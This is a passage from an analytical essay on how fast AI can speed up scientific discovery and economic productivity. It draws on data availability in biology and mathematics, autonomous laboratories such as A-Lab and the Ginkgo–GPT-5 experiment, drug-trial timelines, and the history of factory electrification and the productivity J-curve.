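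Only about $1.3 billion of this is for new work, because the National Institutes of Health is mainly contributing existing data. That is a lot of money for a single scientific dataset, but only about 7% of the estimated cost of reproducing the Protein Data Bank. The OpenAI Foundation committed a further $125 million to public biomedical data in September.

Biohub hopes to have the first large datasets in about a year and models that predict well within five. If it succeeds, a field will have gone from having little data to making useful predictions much faster than structural biology did. There are no results yet, and 朱 warns that more data won't necessarily produce better predictions.

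Access to data may be slower than collection because commercial partners get a year of exclusive use of data they help to produce. Rives defends this in Constantin (2026), *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, saying that companies need some incentive to take part.

### Why mathematics needed no laboratory

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics. In August 2026, an OpenAI model solved ten major open problems using about $2,000 of computing (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In October the company published 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, that 63% of the published results are full solutions, and that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If every attempt cost $1,000, including the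 failures, the total was about $4 million, excluding the cost of training the model.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the hypothesis as arguably the most famous of the dozens of open problems that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved within a few months.

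Checking a proof requires no new measurements. Mathematicians can write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Alpöge published a 17-million-line Lean version of his proof on the day he announced it (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Lean can also check a model's attempts during training, so the model can practise without waiting for a person to check them.

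In mathematics, AI models learned from centuries of written definitions and proofs. People had also prepared the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had to work out what many of the vaguer ones should mean, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Mathematics therefore shows how fast AI can progress without new measurements, but that progress still relied on accumulated human work.

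The results have also had little effect outside mathematics so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects practical uses eventually, but writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct ones yet.

### A shortage of measurements, or less effort?

| Field | What AI could learn from | What each new answer requires | How people check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes | 47 years of measured structures and billions of sequences | The protein's sequence and usually its relatives | Measure the structure, which takes months to years |
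| Weather | Four decades of records from the satellite era | Observations from the past day | Wait a few days |
| Cell responses | Hundreds of millions of cells, but few interventions | A description of the cell and the intervention | Run the experiment |
| Mathematics | Centuries of written proofs | Only the problem | Have a computer check the proof |

The history of AlphaFold is evidence against the idea that AI has done better in mathematics than in cell biology just because AI companies worked harder on mathematics. DeepMind worked on proteins years before AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it succeeded in the part of biology that had an exceptional data archive.

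Other evidence suggests that discovery doesn't necessarily speed up just because a field needs no laboratory. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in the rate of discovery in several fields. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply by August 2026. For example, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 that year, compared with 6 in all of 2025. But seven measures of progress in algorithms, including chess programs and the training speed of small AI models, showed no clear acceleration, even though computers can easily check most of these improvements too.

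METR suggests that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities than on the other problems, that the other problems may be harder for AI, or that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. Any of these could also explain part of the difference between mathematics and biology. But the effect of effort is hard to separate from the effect of quick testing, because companies have good reason to start with fields where they can test a model's answers within minutes.

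Comparisons within one field are better evidence than comparisons between fields because they hold effort fixed. The same AlphaFold network does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and the same weather model does worse without data from balloons and aircraft. These results show that missing data limits current systems, but not how much of the gap between biology and mathematics it explains.

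Researchers could test this in cell biology by training each new generation of AI only on today's datasets and having it predict the results of new, unpublished experiments. If the predictions improved greatly, the main limit would have been the learning method. If they improved only once Biohub's new measurements were added, the main limit would have been the data.

### What a more efficient learner could do without

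AlphaFold may not have needed the whole archive. Many entries are repeats, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* counts 180,000 structures for only about 55,000 distinct proteins. Researchers who later rebuilt the system as an open program, OpenFold, found that it still generalised well when they limited the size and variety of its training set. The step from the first AlphaFold to the second also shows how much a better algorithm can get out of existing measurements. All of this supports Davidson's view that better learning can replace a lot of data.

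His main evidence, the efficiency of human learning, is less helpful here. People learn to drive or keep accounts with a modest amount of practice, but nobody learned to predict protein shapes accurately from amino acid sequences, even though biologists had studied measured structures for decades. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person and remembered every structure might have needed far fewer examples, but no human achievement proves that this is possible.

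How much a more sample-efficient model would help in modeling cells depends on which of Rives's figures is right. If today's methods need data from a few billion cells, a tenfold gain in sample efficiency would reduce the requirement to roughly the amount that already exists. If they need trillions, the gain would have to be several thousandfold. In both cases, the existing data would also have to include enough interventions, which it currently doesn't. A better model could help by choosing the most informative experiments, but somebody would still have to carry them out.

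Weather forecasting sets a firmer limit on how far more efficient learning can replace data collection. A more efficient model might need ten years of past weather data instead of forty, and could fill small gaps in today's observations from nearby readings. But it can't work out from past records where a storm is forming this morning, so people still have to launch weather balloons and replace satellites.

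## How much can automated laboratories speed up experiments?

Biologists and materials scientists need experiments to get new data, but people don't have to carry them all out by hand. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Such a laboratory can work all night and test thousands of samples at once. But it can't make a tumour grow faster or shorten the five years needed to find out whether a drug prevents deaths over that period.

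### The five steps of the cycle

A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders such as possible battery materials. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* summarises its cycle. Software proposes a compound that calculations predict to be stable, along with a recipe. Robots mix the powdered ingredients and react them in a furnace. They then measure the product with X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. A machine-learning program identifies the compounds in the sample from this pattern, and the software uses the result to improve the recipe.

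Software now proposes materials much faster than anyone can make them. Dataconomy's *Periodic Labs raises 300m for AI robotic labs* (2025) credits GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, with discovering over 2 million new crystals in 2023, but most of these were only predictions, and predicting that a crystal is stable doesn't show how to make it. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could let chipmakers stack memory on top of processors without overheating them. All seven found new materials that looked stable in calculations, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four per run. But by the company's count, only one material found by any of the models had a plausible method of making it. Materials like these matter more to recursive AI improvement than drugs because they could lead to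 better AI chips.

Automated experiments still fail for ordinary reasons. A-Lab stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and its robots can't always restart themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely (Sisson 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). Another system, AutoLabs, turns a chemist's plain-language request into instructions for a robot. R&D World reports that AutoLabs loaded the instructions successfully every time for four of five test experiments, but the robot could fully carry out only two.

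Interpretation has caused the most serious dispute so far, because a mistake there can make a failed experiment look like a discovery.

### More experiments or shorter experiments?

Automation can increase throughput, the number of experiments a laboratory finishes per week, without shortening any of them. Suppose a project needs R rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the results of the one before. Each round has n tests that take d days each, the laboratory can run m tests at once, and people or machines need g days between rounds to interpret results and prepare the next tests. As long as m is no larger than n, the project takes about

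T = R × (d × n/m + g)

days. More machines raise m, and faster thinking and better robots reduce g. Better judgement about which tests to run can reduce n and R. For example, a project might need ten rounds of 100 one-day tests, with two days between rounds.

| Laboratory | Time for the project |
|---|---|
| One test at a time | 1,020 days |
| 100 tests at once | 30 days |
| 1,000 tests at once | 30 days |
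| 100 tests at once, no time between rounds | 10 days |
| 100 tests at once, no time between rounds, half as many rounds | 5 days |

The first 100 machines save almost three years, but adding another 900 saves no more time. Beyond 100 machines, the project can go faster only with shorter gaps, fewer rounds, or a faster test.

Sisson reports that A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Most of this speedup is probably higher throughput, since the laboratory runs day and night and handles many samples at once. Automation doesn't shorten the time a sample has to spend in the furnace, which can be several hours for a powder.

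### Seventeen days of work and two years of argument

In November 2023, A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days (HyperAI Super Neural, *Former OpenAI VP and DeepMind Scientist Launch AI‑Powered Science Startup*). Outside chemists examined the results for each compound and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They considered automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns not yet reliable.

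The patterns are hard to interpret because different compounds can produce nearly identical ones. For example, two metals may occupy fixed positions in a predicted crystal but mix at random in a known one. The two crystals' patterns may differ only in a few faint peaks, which a program can easily miss.

The developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in an *Author Correction* after analysing the patterns again by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

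This is a good defence of A-Lab's ability to make a target compound, but it largely concedes the point about discovery. It also came about two years after the original paper. People took far longer to agree on what the compounds were than the 17 days the robots took to make them.

A-Lab would take about 2,600 years to make 2 million crystals at its rate of 36 confirmed compounds every 17 days. A thousand such laboratories could do it in under three years. Having experts check each result for an hour would add 1,000 working years of labor, so reliable automatic interpretation would help about as much as adding many more robots.

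### Six months at Ginkgo

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks avoided most of the difficulty of interpreting results by choosing one that is easy to measure. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which a mixture of cell contents, DNA and chemicals produces a protein without living cells. Their test protein glows green, so a brighter sample contains more of it.

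In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures, and robots in Boston tested them on plates with 384 wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous best published result of $698.

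People contributed more to this than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff loaded the ingredients and wrote the programs that ran the robots. In early rounds, GPT-5 detected that results from identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. Staff then changed some of the solutions so the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Before the fourth round, they also switched to a different DNA design and a better method of preparing the cell contents.

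Some of the saving came from how people set up the experiment. A litre of the best mixture costs about 23% less than a litre of the previous best recipe and produces 27% more protein. Cell contents and DNA made up more than 90% of the previous recipe's cost. The robots added fixed amounts of both, using 17% less of the cell contents and 42% less DNA than that recipe. GPT-5 could choose only the other ingredients, though it still had to find a mixture that produced more protein with less of the expensive material.

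The result may also be narrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the cost reduction covers only one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried to make twelve other proteins with one of the new mixtures, six reached levels that a standard laboratory test could detect.

The project's timing is more informative about bottlenecks than its cost. Each mixture usually had to sit at 30°C for 20 hours. Over six rounds that adds up to five days, less than 3% of the six months. More machines would not shorten this wait, but without any other delays the project could in principle have gone about 36 times faster. The rest of the time went on things such as preparing ingredients, running plates in batches, fixing problems and improving the method. Better AI and robots could shorten most of these. OpenAI says the last three rounds took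 only two months.

The 20 hours weren't completely fixed either. Some plates waited up to 30 hours when equipment was busy, and others spent only six hours in a machine that shook them. An experiment's minimum duration depends partly on the method, and a good researcher, human or AI, may find a faster one.

### What the newer laboratories have produced

A well-funded company can build a laboratory quickly. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the work behind GNoME, founded Periodic Labs in 2025 and raised $300 million. According to *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy* (Bort, 2025), they had already set up a laboratory about seven months after they first discussed the idea. The laboratory makes powders, as A-Lab does. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes the company's main goal as finding a high-temperature superconductor,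 which conducts electricity without resistance at temperatures that are easier to reach than those most superconductors need.

In September 2026, about a year and a half after that first conversation, the company released its first model, Periodic Neon, which interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the company trained Neon partly on data from its own laboratory and that the model beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's own test. Interpreting these patterns is the step that went wrong at A-Lab. If Neon works as well on unfamiliar materials, it could remove a serious bottleneck in materials research, but interpreting experiments better is still short of discovering a new superconductor.

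Other large projects are at a similar or earlier stage. Lila Sciences, an American start-up, is building what it calls AI science factories. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026.

The US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI, had funded 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). SLAC, a national laboratory in California, will lead one of the newest, which is meant to study catalysts with autonomous experiments (SLAC, 2026). The mission's head, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. He has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One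 Year In* (2026).

One of the successes Gil cites is a simulation of the electricity grid that runs 1,000 times faster, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, a news digest. Running a simulation doesn't involve waiting for a physical process, so this speedup is weak evidence of how much faster the mission's laboratories will work. SLAC's catalyst project received its funding too recently to have results.

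### Thirteen years to a new drug

Experiments on living things often take much longer than 20 hours. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the possible benefits of AI, Amodei notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and experiments on people often take years.

In a hypothetical drug programme, researchers spend four years finding a promising drug and one year testing it on animals. Human trials then take seven years across three phases. The first phase tests safety in a small group, the second looks for a benefit and the right dose, and the third compares the drug with existing treatment in a much larger group. Each phase normally waits for the results of the one before. Regulators then need another year to review the results.

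The programme takes 13 years. If autonomous laboratories made the search for a promising drug ten times faster, the programme would take 9.4 years. An instant search would cut that to nine. The laboratories could also find ten times as many promising drugs in the same time, which would eventually give patients more treatments, but each drug would still take nine years to reach them. Hospitals would also need ten times as many volunteers.

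AI could shorten the trials themselves by finding better drugs. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, he says, extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. A standard formula supports him. If half of the patients get the new drug, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit has to continue until about

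31 / (ln h)²

patients have died, where h is the death rate with the new drug divided by the death rate with the old one. If the new drug extends typical survival from 12 months to 14, h is about 0.86 and the trial needs about 1,320 deaths. If it extends survival to 24 months, h is 0.5 and 65 deaths are enough. A trial that needs a twentieth as many deaths can be much smaller, or finish much sooner.

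Amodei's example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which regulators approved in nine months. If a drug needed five months in an automated laboratory and nine months of testing and approval, the 13-year programme would take 14 months. But besides working well, the vaccines had the unusual advantage of being tested during a pandemic. A trial can show that a vaccine prevents a disease only once enough unvaccinated people have caught it, which took only months with Covid. Trials for a slow disease like Alzheimer's don't have this advantage.

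A more effective drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find, either. To be 95% confident that a drug seriously harms fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people without seeing any serious harm. Waymo has the same problem in proving its cars safe. If the harm appears only after five years, researchers have to follow all 3,000 people for five years. Regulators can approve the drug earlier and keep watching for side effects, as they did with the vaccines, but patients then take it before anyone knows the long-term risks.

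### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei doesn't think intelligence can solve everything at once. He suggests that we should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can limit these returns:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and machines take time, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.
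- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already do.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits rule out some of the fastest methods.
- Physical laws can't be broken by anyone.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, AI could find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces an animal experiment. Davidson similarly argues that inputs become easier to substitute over longer periods.

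Dario Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. That period would begin with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks a century of progress in a single year is very unlikely, because experiments take a minimum amount of time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

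The prediction rests mainly on Amodei's estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of progress in biology. He thinks AI could increase that rate at least tenfold. He points out that many successful projects had little money, and that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

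Each of these observations has another possible explanation. Scientists who have made one discovery get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next. Projects that succeed with little money are more likely to be remembered than those that fail. Scientists spent part of the 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. A smarter scientist in the 1980s would also have needed such experiments, though perhaps fewer of them.

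Even if major discoveries came ten times as often, biology as a whole might not progress ten times as fast. If major discoveries account for half of progress and only they sped up, the total pace would rise 5.5-fold, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take 9 to 18 years. AI would have to speed up the other research as well to reach a tenfold increase. Amodei thinks it would, because most of that research follows from the major discoveries and because AI would do nearly all of a biologist's work, including running experiments.

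The number of experiments that have to be done in sequence is just as important. If an animal experiment takes six months, researchers can do 20 in a row in ten years. That may be plenty for one line of research, and laboratories could pursue thousands of lines at once. Amodei thinks many major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other. Human trials allow far fewer attempts. If testing a drug takes nine years, researchers could learn from at most one failure in ten years. If it takes about one year, as Amodei estimates, they could try several times. His forecast for basic biology could therefore be right even if his forecast for cures is far too optimistic.

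### Can researchers skip the slow experiments?

The most direct way to save time is to choose better experiments, and the work at Ginkgo gives some evidence that AI can do this. GPT-5 suggested several of the cheaper ingredients in the previous best recipe before it saw the paper describing that recipe. Its results improved sharply in the fourth round, when it first had the paper, internet access and data analysis tools. But that round was also the first to use the improved DNA and cell contents, so the experiment can't show how many tests better reasoning saved. GPT-5 also tested over 7,000 mixtures in the first round alone, so it was still relying heavily on trial and error.

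Simulation can replace some experiments, as AlphaFold does for many protein shapes. It works less well where researchers lack the measurements to build or check it, as they still do for how cells respond to drugs. Amodei quotes a common objection from sceptics, that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more of it or improve its quality. He replies that AI would also design experiments and invent new instruments. This is a good answer when a new instrument lets researchers answer a thousand questions in one experiment instead of many rounds. It doesn't help much when an experiment takes a long time because the disease progresses slowly.

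For slow diseases, researchers often measure a surrogate, which is something that changes earlier than the outcome they care about. For example, a trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, while a trial that counts strokes takes years. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because long trials have already shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

Surrogates that haven't been checked in such trials can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial then found that patients who took them were more likely to die.

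Ageing is the hardest case. Transformer suggests that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow it. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list curing ageing among the things that even a superintelligence might not be able to do. Animal experiments are faster. Rats live two or three years, so researchers could run about four lifespan studies in a row in ten years. Amodei says some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. But a drug that works in rats may not work in people.

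Amodei thinks the most important thing missing may be a reliable biological marker of human ageing, one that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing. AI could quickly find which markers predict a long life by searching studies that stored blood samples decades ago, because researchers already know how long many of the participants lived. But these studies couldn't show that changing a marker with a new drug makes people live longer, because none of the participants took the drug.

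## How long did earlier technologies wait for the things they needed?

A technology can work well for decades before it makes much difference to the economy. It may first need complementary assets, which are the equipment, skills, records and organisation it requires to pay off. The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which took more than forty years. The economist Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. People now use the same example to predict how slowly AI will spread.

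### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. The engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, cites estimates that turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

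Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, and usually just replaced the steam engine with a large motor. In a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This could save money if the electricity came cheaply from a source such as a dam upriver, but work inside the factory went on as before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could stop one department while the others kept running, and they typically burned 20–25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving on fuel lowered total costs by less than 1%.

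The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, they could also install cranes and better lighting. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from manufacturers enthusiastic about electricity, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

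### Adoption came before the gains

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the figures behind this table.

| Year | Electricity's share of power for driving machinery | Steam's share | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 14% |
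| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 72% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% to more than half, while productivity growth slowed slightly. Productivity took off only in the 1920s. Devine attributes the delay to the type of drive. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common type only around the 1920s, and machines designed for it were probably not in wide use before the end of the First World War.

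David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add higher wages as a second cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and new laws then kept it low. Real hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour and to keep reliable workers.

Britain shows how much this second cause may have mattered. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. But output relative to labour and capital combined grew by only 1.9% a year in British manufacturing between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5% in America in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American manufacturers got more out of electricity because they had long experience with high wages and could hire many high school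 graduates.

Data on individual factories also suggests that installing motors accounted for only part of the rise in productivity. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studied 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to those that didn't. Electricity's share of power grew by 25 percentage points in the 1920s, so a 10% gain at every factory that switched would have raised national output per hour by only about 2.5%, compared with the actual rise of 72%.

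But Damron also cites other estimates, in which electrification accounts for a quarter to a half of that decade's productivity growth. The two results are compatible if the largest gains came from new factories designed around electricity, or from improvements that also reached factories electrified earlier. Some evidence supports this. Outside textiles, electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker than the rest, but established factories that switched to electricity gained less than that.

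### Cost, old equipment or learning?

Before the First World War, the main obstacle to electrifying factories was probably the cost of power. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, so a manufacturer who wanted motors often had to buy a power plant too. Electricity prices then fell substantially as utilities built large turbines and regional networks, and by 1919 most motor capacity ran on purchased power. In North Carolina, Damron found that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Factories owned by corporations were also more likely to use it, mainly because they had more capital.

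Once power was cheap, old equipment became the larger obstacle. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that it didn't pay to replace factories that still worked. Many of those factories weren't very old, because manufacturers had kept buying steam engines. The capacity of engines that drove machinery directly grew 2.6-fold between 1889 and 1909. A shoe factory in Maine still used line shafts in 1962.

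Learning is the hardest part to measure. David thought the country needed many architects and engineers with experience of the new kind of factory, and that they could get this experience only by working out the details in many industries. Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, emphasise what manufacturers already knew. From data on how American plants grow and close, they infer that a plant keeps getting better at using its technology for at least 20 years. An owner who has spent 15 years learning to run a steam-powered factory well may not want to start again with a design that is better in principle but unfamiliar.

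When learning is measured in a more common way, very little of it appears inside plants. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) also found that electricity quickly raised labour productivity, and that organisational changes soon followed. So learning probably delayed the decision to electrify more than it delayed the benefits afterwards. Later adopters could also copy earlier adopters' designs, which may be why Britain electrified so quickly once it had a grid.

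### The productivity J-curve

Adopting a new technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call this *The Productivity J-Curve*. Firms spend time redesigning jobs, training people and putting records in order. This work is an investment that pays off later, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods to prepare the firm to use AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and AI makes everybody 15% more productive.

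| Year | Goods produced | Value of the preparation | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $11.5 million | none | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, though the firm is working as hard and as well as before. It then jumps by 28% in one year, which overstates the gain. Even the 15% gain over the original level is partly a return on the $2 million that the firm invested in preparation. If that investment has to earn 15% a year to be worthwhile, it accounts for $300,000 of the extra $1.5 million, and the true productivity gain is 12%.

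Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to computers. When they counted the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than official figures showed.

The J-curve makes disappointing productivity figures hard to interpret, because a useless technology would look the same in its first years. One check is to calculate how much uncounted investment would hide a real gain. To hide a 1% productivity gain, firms would have to spend about 1% of their output on uncounted preparation, which is equivalent to every employee spending 24 minutes of a 40-hour week learning to use AI.

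### AI and productivity so far

AI has raised productivity in some jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With it, the agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the less experienced agents gained most. The assistant had learned from the firm's past conversations, so the records it needed already existed.

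Gains across many occupations are smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and the study found no noticeable effect on earnings or recorded hours. But the study covers 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do far less on their own than they can now.

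There is also direct evidence of a J-curve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) examined tens of thousands of American manufacturers. Those that adopted AI became less productive at first, and productivity fell most at older firms. Early adopters later grew faster than their competitors. Most of this AI was older technology for tasks such as predicting equipment failures, so the effect may be larger or smaller for today's agents.

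In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of economy-wide productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% so far, or about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI and from shareholders feeling richer, so they would appear even if AI had not yet raised productivity.

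### Build-outs that went much faster

The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Shipyards took about eight months to build the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, and later averaged about six weeks per ship.

The government made this possible by paying for new plants and promising to buy what they produced, so manufacturers didn't have to worry about being left with useless equipment. It also stopped civilian car production in early 1942, which freed factories and workers. Shipyards got faster partly through practice, but the economist Peter Thompson later found that new equipment accounted for much of the improvement that earlier studies had attributed to learning.

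Even with this much money and urgency, annual growth in aircraft production fell from 3.2-fold in 1941 to 2.5-fold in 1942, 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944. It fell partly because the military was getting the aircraft it needed. Wartime production is evidence that a country can build much faster than usual for a few years, but not that each round of building can be quicker than the last.

Covid vaccine development was fast in 2020 for similar reasons. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could prepare factories while the trials were still running. Researchers had also been studying mRNA and related coronaviruses for years. Moderna and its government partners settled on a design within about two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI that designed the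 vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time from sequence to authorisation, though an AI might have done some of the earlier research sooner.

Consumers adopted chatbots quickly because they already had phones, computers and internet connections. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, according to Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The internet had reached only about half that share two years after it opened to commercial use. But most people used AI so little that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Reorganizing a job to make good use of a chatbot takes much longer than trying one.

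Money and urgency therefore help most when the necessary skills and basic designs already exist. A war economy could quickly make a million copies of a good robot, but it could do less to speed up finding out what a good robot needs.

### Did slow adoption hold back electricity itself?

All these lags were in the use of a technology. Similar lags would slow recursive AI improvement only if slower use of AI also slowed its improvement.

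To some extent this happened with electricity. Large steam turbines made power much cheaper, but they paid off only if enough customers bought the power. Factories were slow to switch because electricity was expensive, and it stayed expensive partly because too few factories had switched. Utilities responded by trying to create demand. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

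AI has a similar loop, because customers' payments help to buy the chips for the next model. But investors have been paying for data centres long before the revenue arrives. As long as they do, slow adoption by hospitals and factories need not hold up AI research much. If they stop, it could become a serious constraint within a year or two.

A bigger difference is that AI companies can use AI to improve AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Atkeson and Kehoe's model gives a reason to expect these companies to adopt it quickly. In the model, a transition is slow only if people have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology, and they build up less when its methods change quickly. AI researchers replace their tools every few years, so they lose little by switching again.

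Under the same model, the slow spread of electricity appears unusual. The transition to computers would have been as slow only if more than half of the workforce had worked in organisations with business practices over sixty years old. Practices that old seem unlikely in a software company but more plausible in a court or a university.

METR finds that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, while Furman sees little change in the economy, which is roughly what we would expect from this model. Electrification is therefore good evidence that AI's effects outside AI research could be delayed, but weak evidence that the research loop itself will slow down, except through its need for outside money, chips and data.

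### Could AI workers adopt themselves?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread much as electricity did. They distinguish between better AI methods, products that use these methods, and the adoption of these products, which each move at their own pace. Methods can improve in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They would also call electricity a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

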